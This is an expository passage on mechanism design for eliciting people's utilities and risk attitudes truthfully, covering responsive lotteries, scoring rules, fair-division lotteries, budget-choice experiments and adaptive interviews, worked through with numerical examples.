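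- An alternative with a higher reported utility has a higher chance, and two alternatives have equal chances only if their reported utilities are equal.
- As x rises, p₂ rises while p₁ and p₃ fall.
- The rates of change satisfy x·p₂′(x) + p₃′(x) = 0.

Under the last condition, a respondent who slightly raises her report x gains some chance of the middle alternative and loses chances of the best and the worst, in the proportions x and 1 − x. Someone whose probability equivalent for the middle alternative is x would be indifferent to this exchange. If the respondent's true utility for the middle alternative is u, her expected utility is u·p₂(x) + p₃(x). Its derivative is (u − x)·p₂′(x), so her best report is x = u, as in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

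One rule that satisfies the conditions is the quadratic rule:

p₁ = (1 − x)²/6, p₂ = (1 + 2x)/6, p₃ = (4 − x²)/6

A false report then lowers expected utility by (x − u)²/6, a third of the loss under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. This is because the quadratic rule is equivalent to running that procedure with probability 1/3, giving the person their reported favourite with probability 1/2, and giving them the middle alternative with probability 1/6. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure assumes that the best and worst prizes are already known, which is reasonable for sums of money but not for restaurants or holidays. The responsive lottery also elicits the ranking, but this weakens the penalty for misreporting the middle utility.

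Designers have some control over how the penalty for lying varies with a respondent's true utility. Feige and Tennenholtz also give a cubic rule, with p₂ = (1 + 3x²)/8 and p₃ = (6 − 2x³)/8. It penalises small lies about twice as heavily as the quadratic rule does when the true utility is 0.9, and less than a quarter as heavily when it is 0.1. The cubic rule would therefore suit an interviewer who expects very cautious respondents, since they value a middling prize almost as much as the best one.

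To handle more than three alternatives, the designer can draw three at random and apply a three-alternative rule. This preserves truthfulness, but a tiny change in a report can then make the chances jump. Feige and Tennenholtz worry that a respondent who is unsure of her own utilities would waste time deliberating between nearly identical reports. The spherical rule has no such jumps. Feige and Tennenholtz imagine a screen with a slider for each alternative and a pie chart of the chances that changes as the respondent moves the sliders.

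### The link to probability forecasts

Statisticians had solved a similar problem for forecasts. A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the probabilities she reported and the event that then happens, so that reporting her true beliefs maximizes her expected payment. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. The Brier score, for example, is 2xᵢ − 1 − Σxⱼ² if event i happens, where xⱼ is the reported probability of event j. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects a score of −0.42 if she says so, and −0.60 if she claims to be certain of rain.

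Her expected score is the sum of each event's probability times the payment for that event. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each alternative's utility times the chance of getting it. The two formulas have the same form, with utilities in place of probabilities and chances in place of payments.

The correspondence is imperfect because chances, unlike payments, must add up to 1, and utilities, unlike probabilities, have an arbitrary zero and unit. Feige and Tennenholtz conclude that there is "no immediate equivalence", but they give ways to convert each kind of rule into the other. Adding two artificial alternatives with utilities 0 and 1 turns the quadratic lottery rule into the Brier score. In the opposite direction, the designer rescales the payments to serve as chances and then assigns the remaining chance. Sharing it equally among the alternatives fails because, with the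 Brier score, the respondent then does best to exaggerate her preference for her favourite as much as possible. Giving it to the worst alternative works, provided that the others first receive fixed chances large enough to keep the worst one the least likely. The worst alternative has utility 0, so the remainder adds nothing to her expected utility.

Frongillo and Kash show that both kinds of rule have the same structure. If we plot Maya's expected utility from a given report against her true utility for £25, we get a straight line. The upper edge of all these lines is a convex curve that shows the most she can achieve at each true utility. Under a truthful rule, the line for each report touches the curve at the point where that report is true. For the quadratic rule, the curve is (4 + u + u²)/6. The line for a report of 0.8 touches it at u = 0.8 and is 0.015 below it at u = 0.5, so Maya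 loses 0.015 by reporting 0.8 if her true utility is 0.5. A forecaster's expected score can be plotted in the same way, so a designer can obtain scoring rules and lottery rules from the same kind of convex curve.

### What truthful answers cost

If the interviewer gave Maya her favourite alternative, her utility would be 1 instead of 0.789. This loss hardly matters to a laboratory that wants information and has no wish to give her £100. It matters much more when the alternatives are real decisions, because an assistant that chose her restaurant by the spherical rule would regularly take her to places she likes less to learn how strong her preferences are.

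The spherical rule's drawback gets worse with more alternatives, because the rule never gives any of n alternatives a chance above 2/n. The favourite wins at most half the time with four alternatives and at most a fifth of the time with ten. Feige and Tennenholtz suggest that four is a good number in practice.

Giving people their reported favourite most of the time and running the lottery only occasionally reduces their expected sacrifice and keeps the procedure strictly incentive compatible. If the lottery runs one time in twenty, Maya's expected sacrifice falls from 0.211 to about 0.011. But the penalty for reporting 0.8 instead of 0.5 also falls to a twentieth, from 0.016 to 0.0008. However often the lottery runs, her expected sacrifice is about thirteen times what she would lose by telling that lie. Feige and Tennenholtz point out that such combinations can come as close as one likes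 to always giving people their favourite, but do not advocate using them.

People may not respond to the diluted incentive as the arithmetic implies. *All probabilities are equal, but some probabilities are more equal than others* (Letsou, Naeh and Segal) builds on earlier findings that people do not treat a multi-stage lottery as equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. A respondent who thinks only about the stage in which the lottery runs would feel its full incentive, even if that stage is unlikely to occur.

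Another way to economize is to run the full lottery for only a few people. Feige and Tennenholtz give the example of a company that wants to give every employee a $100 gift certificate and gets a discount if nearly all the certificates are for one store chain. It offers a small random sample of employees a lottery whose prizes are a certificate for one chain, a certificate for another, $50 in cash and $100 in cash. The cash prizes put the employees' answers on a common scale. The sampled employees face the full penalty for lying, and the company uses their answers to choose a chain for everyone else. This suits a company that wants to know what its employees typically like, but it does not help an assistant that has to learn its own user's risk attitude.

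A respondent may also regret her report after the draw. Under the spherical rule, Maya's honest report gives her a 4.5% chance of getting nothing. If that happens, she may wish she had reported (0, 1, 1), which would have ruled it out. A respondent who foresees this regret has a reason to overstate the value of £25, which would make her look more risk averse than she is. Feige and Tennenholtz suggest adding some chance of a draw in which all alternatives are equally likely. No report can then rule out the worst outcome, but her favourite also becomes less likely.

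### Respondents who violate expected utility

Responsive lotteries assume that the respondent maximises expected utility. Omar, the pessimist, does not, because he values money at face value but treats a chance p as if it were p². Suppose the prizes are nothing, £49 and £100. His probability equivalent for £49 is 0.70. His best report under the lottery's quadratic rule is about 0.61, which is too low, while the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) procedure led him to report 0.97, which is too high. The lottery is therefore less misleading in his case. Using the power formula, an interviewer would compute a ρ of about 0.3 from the lottery, 0.5 from his true probability equivalent and 0.96 from the BDM procedure.

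The most direct reply to Karni and Safra was that people may consider each question separately. That reply doesn't apply here, because Omar faces only one question and can see the chances on the screen.

Omar also has reason to dislike the kind of lottery the procedure offers. Dillenberger and Segal (2024) study the allocation of several types of goods among people whose preferences over lotteries are strictly quasi-convex. Such people, including Omar, like a mixture of two lotteries less than the better one. In every efficient allocation, almost all of them receive lotteries over at most two outcomes. The spherical rule usually spreads the chances over all the alternatives, so it may hurt people like Omar more than an expected utility calculation suggests.

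### Prizes that someone can deliver

The respondent must believe she will actually receive whichever outcome the lottery selects. Feige and Tennenholtz's examples are modest, such as airline seats, gift certificates, and putting one's hand in water at various unpleasant but harmless temperatures. Nobody could run a lottery whose outcomes included losing a pension or becoming seriously ill, although these are among the risks an assistant most needs guidance on. Utilities measured with smaller prizes may not apply to such risks.

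The list of alternatives must also be complete. If the respondent could get nothing, the designer has to include "nothing" as an alternative and ask for its utility.

### Which partial information a lottery can elicit

An interviewer who needs only one fact about a person's utility function can fail to elicit it by asking for that fact alone, as the airline did when it asked only whether the window was a passenger's favourite seat. Azrieli and colleagues ask more generally which facts about a person's ranking an interviewer can elicit without knowing that person's attitude to risk.

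The airline can get the passenger to rank all three seats truthfully by drawing two at random and giving her the one she ranked higher. Her first choice then has a chance of 2/3, her second 1/3 and her last none. The airline can also elicit just her least favourite seat by asking her to name it and tossing a coin between the other two. If she names a different seat, she loses her chance of getting that one and may get her least favourite.

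If passengers are asked only for their second-choice seat, no set of lotteries can make the truthful answer best for every passenger. Suppose one passenger's utilities for the window, aisle and middle seats are 3, 2 and 0, and another's are 0, 2 and 3. Both should answer "the aisle", so the lottery attached to that answer must be better than any other for both of them. Because expected utility is an average, that lottery must also be best for a third passenger whose utilities are halfway between theirs, at 1.5, 2 and 1.5. But the aisle is her favourite seat, so she would have to lie to get that lottery. In general, truthful elicitation requires that if two people should give the same answer, everyone whose utilities lie between theirs should give it too. Azrieli and colleagues call this condition convexity and show that it is necessary but not always sufficient.

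The same reasoning limits which questions about risk attitudes can elicit truthful answers. Suppose an interviewer uses the prizes £0, £25 and £100 to ask only whether a person's ρ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The true answer is no for people with a ρ of 0.2 or 0.6, whose utilities for £25 are 0.33 and 0.57. If the lotteries make no the better answer for both of them, they also make it the better answer for someone whose utility is the midpoint, 0.45. But her ρ is about 0.43, so her true answer is yes. Asking whether ρ is above a single threshold avoids this problem, and one choice between two gambles can answer that question.

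These results also depend on whether respondents trust the stated odds. The question about the least favourite seat needs an exactly fair coin. A passenger may lie if she suspects that the coin is biased towards her first choice when she names one seat and against it when she names another. Azrieli and colleagues show that if respondents may hold any beliefs about the odds, the interviewer can elicit only what choices from a list of menus would reveal.

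Respondents can also undermine a lottery by changing the outcome after the draw. Kaji (2026), in *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs*, considers trials of several treatments in which some participants abandon the one they are assigned. Kaji proposes asking participants beforehand which treatment they prefer and making that treatment somewhat more likely. With three treatments, for example, the reported one might have a 40% chance and the others 30% each. Any such increase makes naming the true favourite strictly better than naming another treatment.

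But no assignment lottery gives participants a strict incentive to reveal their ranking of the other treatments. Suppose two participants both like treatment A best, but one prefers B to C and the other prefers C to B. If both would switch to A whatever the draw assigned them, they care only about how much trouble the switch would be. That trouble may be the same for both. They would then have the same preferences over lotteries, so no rule could make each of them strictly prefer to report their own ranking. Kaji contrasts this with the setting of Azrieli and colleagues, in which the draw is final and the full ranking can be elicited. An airline that let passengers swap seats after a responsive lottery would face a similar problem, since their reports would partly reflect how easily they could get out of each seat.

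## Dividing a resource by lottery

A responsive lottery gives one person one of several separate alternatives. But often several people share a single resource, such as storage space, computing time or grant money, and each cares only about how much she gets. Feige and Tennenholtz (2014) designed a lottery for this case in *On fair division of a homogeneous good*, in which nobody can gain by misreporting what she wants. The reports also reveal something about risk attitudes, because cautious people ask for a more even division.

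### What counts as a fair share

Suppose Maya and a colleague, Leo, have two hours of server time to divide. Maya values x hours at √x, and Leo values them at x² because his program produces little until it has run for a long time. Maya prefers an hour each, worth 1 to her, to a coin toss for both hours, worth ½ × √2 ≈ 0.71. Leo prefers the toss, worth ½ × 4 = 2 to him, to a single hour, worth 1.

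Feige and Tennenholtz define a person's fair share as the average utility people would get if everyone had her utility function and they divided the resource to maximize their total utility. Two people like Maya would take an hour each, so her fair share is 1. Two people like Leo would give both hours to one of them, for a total utility of 4, so his fair share is 2. The definition measures each person's result against her own utilities, so nobody has to compare Maya's utilities with Leo's. It does need a fixed zero point, which Feige and Tennenholtz set at receiving nothing.

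If everyone's utility is concave, an equal split gives everyone their full fair share. If everyone's is convex, giving the whole resource to a random person does the same. When tastes differ, it may be impossible to give everyone their full fair share. Maya and Leo, for example, have two hours to divide, and each needs at least an hour on average, so each must average exactly an hour. That is enough for Maya only if she always gets one hour, but enough for Leo only if he always gets both hours or nothing, so they cannot both reach their fair share.

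### Packing the parts into bins

Let n people share n units of the resource. The lottery has three steps:

1. Each person reports a partition of the whole resource into n parts, some of which may be zero.
2. The organiser packs all the parts into 2n − 1 bins. The parts in a bin may not add up to more than n units, and no bin may hold two parts from the same person.
3. The organiser draws one bin, with equal chances, and gives each person the part she has in it. Anyone without a part in that bin gets nothing.

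Maya should report (1, 1) and Leo (2, 0). With two people there are three bins, which the organiser can pack like this:

| Bin | Maya's part | Leo's part | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | none | 1 |

Maya gets an hour with probability 2/3, so her expected utility is 2/3. Leo gets both hours with probability 1/3, so his is 4/3. Each receives two thirds of their fair share.

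To see why these are their best reports, note that every part a person reports is in exactly one bin. She therefore receives each of her parts with probability 1/(2n − 1), and if she calls them r₁ to rₙ:

expected utility = [u(r₁) + u(r₂) + … + u(rₙ)] / (2n − 1)

Other people's reports can affect which bin holds which part, but not the number of bins or a person's chance of getting each part. Whatever the others report, she does best by choosing the partition whose parts have the highest total utility, so the procedure is strategyproof. If Leo reported (1, 1), his expected utility would fall from 4/3 to 2/3, and if Maya reported (2, 0), hers would fall from 0.67 to 0.47.

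The guarantee follows from the same formula. By definition, the highest total utility that n parts can have is n times her fair share, so her expected utility is n/(2n − 1) of her fair share. This fraction is 67% for two people, 53% for ten, and above half for any number of people.

### Why 2n − 1 bins are enough

The argument works only if the organiser can always fit the parts into 2n − 1 bins. Feige and Tennenholtz prove that this is possible by describing a way to pack them. The organiser puts each of the n − 1 largest parts into a bin of its own, which leaves n empty bins. Let s be the size of the largest remaining part. The organiser then goes through the people one at a time, putting each person's largest remaining part into the emptiest of the n bins, her next largest into the next emptiest, and so on. This keeps the contents of any two of these bins within s of each other.

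If one bin overflowed, it would hold more than n units, and each of the other n − 1 bins would hold more than n − s. Together they would hold more than n + (n − 1)(n − s) = n² − (n − 1)s units. But all the reported parts add up to at most n², and the n − 1 largest account for at least (n − 1)s of that. The remaining parts therefore total at most n² − (n − 1)s, so no bin can overflow.

No procedure can guarantee everyone a larger fraction of their fair share. Suppose n − 1 people each have a file that fills the entire storage space, and one person has a file that needs a single unit. Only one of them can store a file. Each person with a large file has a fair share worth 1/n of the file's value, so she needs a 1/(2n − 1) chance of storing it to get the guaranteed fraction. The person with the small file has a fair share worth its full value, so he needs a chance of n/(2n − 1). The n people's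 chances add up to 1, so one person's chance can rise only if another's falls.

That is a worst case, and simpler methods can do better for particular groups. A coin toss for both hours would give Leo his full fair share and Maya 71% of hers, so both would prefer it to the bins. But the organiser doesn't know their utilities beforehand, and giving everything to one random person can do badly in a larger group. If ten people share ten hours this way, someone with Maya's utility function receives only 32% of her fair share.

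### The resource left over

The bins have room for (2n − 1)n units in total, and the reported parts fill at most n² of that. On average, the lottery therefore leaves at least (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of the resource unused, which is a third for two people and nearly half for a large group. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel, 2012) presents a method that also discards part of what it divides to keep people truthful. The method divides several goods at once and guarantees each person at least 37% of what she would get under a different standard of fairness.

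If the organiser gave the leftovers to one of the people in the drawn bin, people would adjust their reports to get more of them. Feige and Tennenholtz instead suggest choosing one person at random, ignoring her report, and packing the bins as if she had asked for the whole resource. After the draw, she gets whatever the others leave. Her report does not affect this amount, so she has no reason to misreport. The method assumes that having more of the resource never makes anyone worse off, which may not hold for a researcher who cannot spend a large grant within the rules. In the server example, this version raises Maya to about 80% of her fair share and Leo to about 83%. Everyone keeps at least the original guarantee, but people may receive different fractions of their fair shares.

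Using fewer bins when the reports allow it would also reduce the waste, but it would give people a new reason to lie. Suppose Leo's utility were x^1.2 and Maya reported (1, 1). Leo's true best partition, (2, 0), requires three bins and gives him an expected utility of 0.77. If he also reported (1, 1), two bins would be enough, and he would get an hour for certain, with a utility of 1.

Feige and Tennenholtz avoid this by using everyone else's reports to calculate, for each person, a number of bins m that would be enough whatever that person reported. The person then gets each of her parts with probability 1/m, and her own report cannot change m. When all n people have strictly concave utility, m is n + 1. Ten such people would each receive 91% of their fair share instead of 53%, but two people would do no better, because they would still need three bins.

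### How much a partition reveals

Maya reports (1, 1) because her utility is concave, and anyone else whose utility is strictly concave does the same. Moving a little time from a larger part to a smaller one raises their total utility until all the parts are equal. Under the power formula, everyone with a positive ρ reports (1, 1), and everyone with a negative ρ reports (2, 0). Someone with a ρ of 0 is indifferent between all the partitions that use both hours.

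The report therefore shows which way a person's utility curve bends but not how sharply. People with a ρ of 0.1 and people with a ρ of 0.5 both report (1, 1), although the assistant's choice between £40 and the toss changes at a ρ of 0.24.

A partition can reveal more when the utility curve changes direction. If four people share four hours, and one of them has a program that needs exactly two hours, she reports (2, 2, 0, 0). The organiser learns how much time she needs, which is useful for running a server but doesn't measure her attitude to risk. Feige and Tennenholtz chose partitions partly to keep the reports short, so nobody has to state a utility for every possible amount. This makes the lottery convenient for dividing a resource but less suitable for measuring people's risk attitudes.

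### Dividing a budget between two states

Dividing two hours into two parts is like choosing how much time to receive in each of two equally likely events. Each hour added to one event takes an hour from the other, so every risk-averse person wants the same amount in both. If giving up an hour in one event added more than an hour to the other, a person could get more time on average by accepting an unequal division, and how unequal a division she accepted would show how risk-averse she is.

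*Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty* (Choi, Fisman and colleagues, 2007) used this idea to measure risk attitudes. *Context matters* (Zhou and Hey, 2017) traces it to a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes. Suppose an interviewer gives Maya £60 to spend before a coin toss. Each pound she would receive if the coin lands heads costs £1, and each pound she would receive if it lands tails costs £2. She could buy a payout of £60 for heads and nothing for tails, £20 for each, or anything in between.

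Let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts she buys for heads and tails, and p₁ and p₂ their prices. She chooses them to maximise ½u(x₁) + ½u(x₂), and she cannot spend more than her budget. At the best division, a little more spending on heads adds as much utility as the same spending on tails:

u′(x₁)/p₁ = u′(x₂)/p₂

Here u′(x) is the utility of a small additional amount, per pound, when she already has x pounds. Under the power formula it is proportional to x^(−ρ), so the condition becomes:

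(x₂/x₁)^ρ = p₁/p₂, and therefore x₁/x₂ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/ρ)

With prices of 1 and 2, the ratio of the two holdings is 2^(1/ρ). With equal prices, the ratio is 1 for every positive ρ, which is why the division of the server time revealed so little about ρ.

| ρ | Ratio of holdings | Bought for heads | Bought for tails | Partition of two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | £60 | £0 | any |
| 0.3 | 10.1 | £50.07 | £4.97 | (1, 1) |
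| 0.5 | 4 | £40 | £10 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 2 | £30 | £15 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | 1.41 | £24.85 | £17.57 | (1, 1) |

The interviewer calculates Maya's ρ from her choice by rearranging the formula to ρ = ln(p₂/p₁)/ln(x₁/x₂). If she buys £40 for heads and £10 for tails, her ρ is ln 2/ln 4 = 0.5. The assistant's threshold of 0.24 corresponds to buying about £54 for heads and £3 for tails.

One such division gives an exact value of ρ, whereas a single choice between two gambles gives only a range. This holds only for risk-averse people. Someone with a negative ρ spends the whole budget on the cheaper event, just as a risk-neutral person does, so the interviewer cannot tell how risk-seeking she is. Zhou and Hey report the same problem in fitting utility functions to the choices of risk-neutral and risk-seeking subjects.

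The incentive to answer carefully is again weak. Maya values her true choice as much as £22.50 for sure. If she instead bought £30 for heads and £15 for tails, the interviewer's estimate of her ρ would double, but she would value the result at £21.86, only 64p less.

### From one division to fifty

Choi and colleagues had 93 subjects each divide fifty budgets between two accounts by clicking on a line. A computer drew the prices at random for each round. The researchers paid each subject the contents of one account from one randomly drawn round. For about half the subjects, the two accounts were equally likely to be paid, and for the rest, one account was twice as likely as the other.

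With many budgets, the researchers could plot the logarithm of the ratio of holdings against the logarithm of the price ratio. Under the power formula, the points lie on a straight line with slope 1/ρ, and small mistakes scatter them around it. One subject always bought nearly equal amounts, like someone with an extremely high ρ. Another spent about the same amount of money on each account, as a person with a ρ of 1 would. No subject who faced equally likely accounts put everything in the cheaper one every time, which is what a risk-neutral person would do.

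Many subjects did not fit the line. They bought equal amounts when the prices were close and unequal amounts only when the prices were further apart. Expected utility with a smooth curve does not produce this pattern, because even a small price difference should lead a person to buy a little more of the cheaper account. Choi and colleagues therefore added a second number, α, that multiplies the utility of the worse of the two outcomes. A person with an α of 1 follows expected utility, while one with an α above 1 gives the worse outcome extra weight, which economists call disappointment aversion.

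When account 1 is the cheaper one, the ratio of holdings becomes:

x₁/x₂ = (p₂/(αp₁))^(1/ρ) if p₂/p₁ is above α, and 1 otherwise

Suppose a person has a ρ of 0.5 and an α of 1.5. With prices of 1 and 2, her ratio of holdings is 1.78 instead of 4, so an interviewer using the simple formula would compute a ρ of 1.2. Choi and colleagues estimated both numbers for 80 subjects, after excluding people whose choices were too erratic or followed special rules. Of the 80, 56 had an α above 1. The median ρ was 0.48, while fitting the simple formula gave a median ρ of 0.90. The researchers suspect that the simple method overstates risk aversion because it has to leave out choices in which a subject put everything in one account.

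The value of ρ also depends on what a person counts as her money. The formula treats the payment as all she has. If Maya thinks of her winnings as an addition to the £100 in her purse, she compares totals of £140 and £110, and the same choice implies a ρ of about 2.9. Choi and colleagues could not observe their subjects' wealth and followed the usual practice of setting it to zero.

### What each design assumes about lotteries

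Feige and Tennenholtz's lottery can give a person a best report even if she does not rank lotteries by their expected utility. If she reports a partition into n parts, she faces 2n − 1 equally likely outcomes. She receives a different part in each of n outcomes and nothing in the other n − 1. Other people's reports do not change these chances. If she has a favourite among the lotteries she can create, her best report is the partition that creates it.

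Feige and Tennenholtz illustrate this with four people sharing four units. One of them values one unit at 1 and two or more units at 2. For her, the partitions (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1, 0) all have a total utility of 4. She may prefer the last because it keeps both one unit and two units possible and saves her from choosing between them. No utility function is consistent with a strict preference for it, since as a lottery it is the average of the other two. But she can report it without risk that the others' reports will make her regret the choice of partition.

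The guarantee of n/(2n − 1) and the inference from a partition to the shape of a utility curve both depend on people maximising expected utility. Suppose Omar takes Leo's place. He values each hour of server time equally, but he squares the chance of winning when he values a lottery. Reporting (2, 0) gives him a one-in-three chance of two hours, which he values at 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22. Reporting (1, 1) gives him a two-in-three chance of one hour, which he values at (2/3)² = 0.44. He therefore reports (1, 1), and the organiser concludes that his utility curve flattens, although it is a straight line.

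An interviewer who used a single budget would misjudge Omar even more. He gives the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 1/4 and the worse one 3/4, so his α is 3. When heads costs £1 and tails costs £2, he buys £20 for each side of the coin, and the simple formula gives an infinite ρ. If the price of tails rises to £4, he spends everything on heads, which implies a ρ of 0. An interviewer who saw both choices would notice that no single ρ fits them. One of Choi and colleagues' subjects behaved roughly this way.

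Varying the prices can therefore show that the curvature of a person's utility does not fully explain her caution, but with two equally likely states it cannot show what explains the rest. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ever Since Allais* that disappointment aversion and Omar's kind of pessimism lead to the same formula in that case. To tell such theories apart, they asked subjects to divide budgets among three equally likely states.

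Dembo and colleagues then calculated how far they would have to shrink each subject's budgets before her choices fitted a theory. With reductions of up to 5%, 63% of the subjects chose as if they had a consistent ranking of the options. Only 28% also avoided options that were plainly worse than others they could afford, and 16% fitted expected utility. So dropping the independence condition would not be enough to explain most subjects' choices. Adding an α can help with some people, but not with someone who buys more of the higher-priced account when both are equally likely to pay.

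The method of analysis also matters. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024, revised 2026), Kim, Kovach and colleagues simulated people with known values of ρ and disappointment aversion, gave language models up to 125 of a person's budget choices, and had them recommend divisions for new budgets. For a typical simulated person, GPT-5's recommendations moved towards the correct ρ as the number of examples grew, but barely reflected the person's disappointment aversion. Claude and standard statistical learning methods generally recovered both, so the choices contained the information that GPT-5 missed. However, the simulated people made no errors in their choices, which makes them much easier to learn from than the laboratory subjects.

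## Interviews in which each question depends on earlier answers

A long list of fixed questions wastes much of a respondent's time. Once Maya has accepted £30 in place of the coin toss for £100, an interviewer learns nothing more by offering her £60. A system that chooses each question based on the last answer can halve the range of possible values every time. It needs only seven questions to find her certainty equivalent to within £1, whereas a price list would need about a hundred rows. *Incremental Decision Making Under Risk with the Weighted Expected Utility Model* (Gilbert, Benabbou and colleagues, 2017) presents a procedure of this kind, which asks questions only until there is enough information about the person's preferences to make a robust decision. If Maya were choosing between £40 and the toss, the system could stop as soon as her ρ was clearly above 0.24.

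But random problem selection makes lying pointless only if the interviewer fixes the questions in advance. When the questions adapt, each answer also affects what the respondent can win later. She may then accept a slightly worse result on one question to get better questions afterwards.

### The trade-off method

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) presents the trade-off method, which is meant to measure utility curves without relying on people to treat probabilities correctly. The respondent compares two gambles, instead of a gamble and a sure sum. For example, the first gamble might pay £16 if a coin lands heads and £9 if it lands tails. The second pays only £1 on tails, and the respondent says how much it would have to pay on heads for the two gambles to be equally good.

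For Maya, the first gamble is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 3 = 3.5. She names £36, because ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 is also 3.5. The interviewer then replaces the £16 in the first gamble with her £36 and asks again. Omar, who values money at face value but is pessimistic about odds, goes through the same interview:

| Question | Maya's first gamble | Maya's answer | Omar's first gamble | Omar's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
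| 1 | £16 or £9 | £36 | £16 or £9 | £40 |
| 2 | £36 or £9 | £64 | £40 or £9 | £64 |
| 3 | £64 or £9 | £100 | £64 or £9 | £88 |

The answers in each chain are equally far apart in utility. To see why, let a and b be the weights that a person gives to heads and tails, and let x₁ be the first answer. The two gambles are equally good, so:

a·u(x₁) + b·u(£1) = a·u(£16) + b·u(£9)

u(x₁) − u(£16) = (b/a)·[u(£9) − u(£1)]

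The right-hand side is the same for every question because the tails prizes and the weights never change. Each answer is therefore the same amount of utility above the last, whatever a and b are. Maya's weights are ½ and ½. Omar gives ¼ to the better outcome and ¾ to the worse one, so his weights stay the same only if heads is always the better outcome, which means the chain has to start above £9.

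Maya's steps grow from £20 to £28 to £36, which shows that her curve flattens. Omar's are all £24, which correctly shows that his is straight. Their certainty equivalents for the £100 coin toss could not have revealed this difference, because both are £25.

The interviewer doesn't have to know the probabilities. In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between operations whose benefit depended on the disease. The chain started at six years of life. The average answers of the 41 people in the final analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years, so the steps grew only moderately. Twenty of these people also gave probability equivalents. The first answer is a quarter of the way up the utility scale, so its probability equivalent should have been 0.25, but the average was 0.54. Much of their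 apparent caution therefore seems to come from how people treat probabilities rather than from the curvature of utility.

An assistant acting for Omar would need his weights as well as his utility curve. The straight curve alone implies he prefers the toss to £40, but he would take the £40.

### How a false first answer pays

Wakker and Deneffe's choices were hypothetical, so nobody could profit from a false answer, but Maya could if the prizes were real. Suppose the interviewer draws one of the three questions and then a heads prize for the second gamble, up to £100 above the heads prize of the first. Maya plays the second gamble if the drawn prize is at least as high as the one she named, and otherwise plays the first.

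If she names £64 instead of £36 in the first question, the next question starts from £64. From then on she can answer truthfully, naming £100 and then £144. The table shows what each question is worth to her as a sure sum:

| Question drawn | True first answer (£36) | False first answer (£64) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.65 | £19.34 |
| 2 | £27.04 | £35.61 |
| 3 | £35.61 | £46.35 |
| Whole interview | £27.43 | £32.77 |

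The lie costs her £1.31 if the interviewer draws the first question, because she may end up with the worse gamble. It gains her £8.57 or £10.74 if the interviewer draws one of the others. The incentive to lie is therefore much stronger than the incentive to tell the truth in the procedures with fixed questions, where a moderate lie typically costs her less than £1.

The interviewer sees steps of £48, £36 and £44. From the first two, he computes a ρ of −0.38 and concludes that she is risk seeking. If she had exaggerated every step by the same amount of utility, he would have measured her curve correctly. But her last answer can't improve any later question, so she has no reason to exaggerate it. Steering of this kind tends to enlarge the early steps, which makes people look less risk averse than they are.

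### Rising offers and falling payment chances

Echenique and Prasad also analyse how long a respondent should wait before accepting when the interviewer offers a rising sum in place of a gamble. The best time to accept depends on the chance that the interviewer pays the accepted offer.

Let c be her certainty equivalent, xₜ the offer in round t, and pₜ the chance of receiving that offer if she accepts it. If she doesn't receive it, she plays the gamble, which is worth u(c) to her. So:

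expected utility = pₜ·u(xₜ) + (1 − pₜ)·u(c) = u(c) + pₜ·[u(xₜ) − u(c)]

Maya gains nothing by accepting at her true value, because xₜ then equals c. Waiting raises the offer but usually lowers the chance of receiving it. If the offers rise in steps of £5 and every question asked is equally likely to count, pₜ is 1/t. Maya and everyone else with a ρ of 0.5 or less then do best to wait for £100, although they have only a one-in-twenty chance of receiving it. Their reports are identical, so the interviewer can't work out their true values.

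Echenique and Prasad solve this by making the chance of payment fall rapidly from one offer to the next. The respondent still gains by waiting for one more offer, but not by waiting for two. Someone whose true value is exactly £25 therefore accepts at £30. The report is false, but the interviewer knows how the respondent arrived at it. Echenique and Prasad prove that, under some further assumptions about the possible utility curves, a report of £30 implies a true value between £20 and £30. The analyst can get as close to the true value as necessary by using smaller steps between offers, but the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the error.

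Their proof requires a very steep fall:

pₜ₊₁ < pₜ·Kℓ/(2M)

ℓ is the step between offers, K is the least utility that an extra pound adds, and M is the difference in utility between the best and worst prizes. For Maya's curve, ℓ = 5, K = 0.05 and M = 10, so each offer's chance must be less than 1/80 of the previous offer's. Even if the first offer is certain to count, the chance of receiving the sixth offer, £30, is below one in three billion. Her best report still reveals her value, but she has almost no reason to care what she reports.

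If the interviewer can assume that nobody is risk seeking, the chances can fall more slowly, with each slightly less than half the previous one. If each is 40% of the previous one, Maya has a 1% chance of receiving the £30. Reporting £30 is worth 5p more to her than telling the truth, and only 1p more than holding out for £35. With steps of £1, her chance of receiving the offer just above her true value would be about one in nine billion. More precise measurement therefore weakens the incentive, which is weakest for the least risk-averse people because they accept latest.

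Halving the range with each question saves time but makes it easier for people to steer later offers by answering falsely. Suppose there are seven possible offers from £12.50 to £87.50, and one of the three questions asked is picked at random to count. If Maya answers truthfully, the interviewer offers £50, £25 and £12.50, and the interview is worth £32 to her. If she falsely refuses the £50, the interviewer offers £75 and then £62.50. She accepts both, and the interview is worth £52 to her.

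To prevent this, Echenique and Prasad make the payment depend only on the final report, with the same falling chances as before. The order of the questions then doesn't matter, and their number grows only with log(1/ε), but the incentives are still weak.

Another approach is to work out the respondent's switching point from her answers and apply it to a row drawn from a complete price list. The penalty for lying is then as small as in the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, but much larger than one part in billions. Johnson, Baillon and colleagues (2021), in *Prince*, credit Ding with a similar idea in a 2007 experiment, which used a model fitted to people's answers to make the paid choice for them. Johnson and colleagues object that respondents can't see how an answer will affect that choice and have to trust the experimenter.

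### Learning beliefs without rewarding lies

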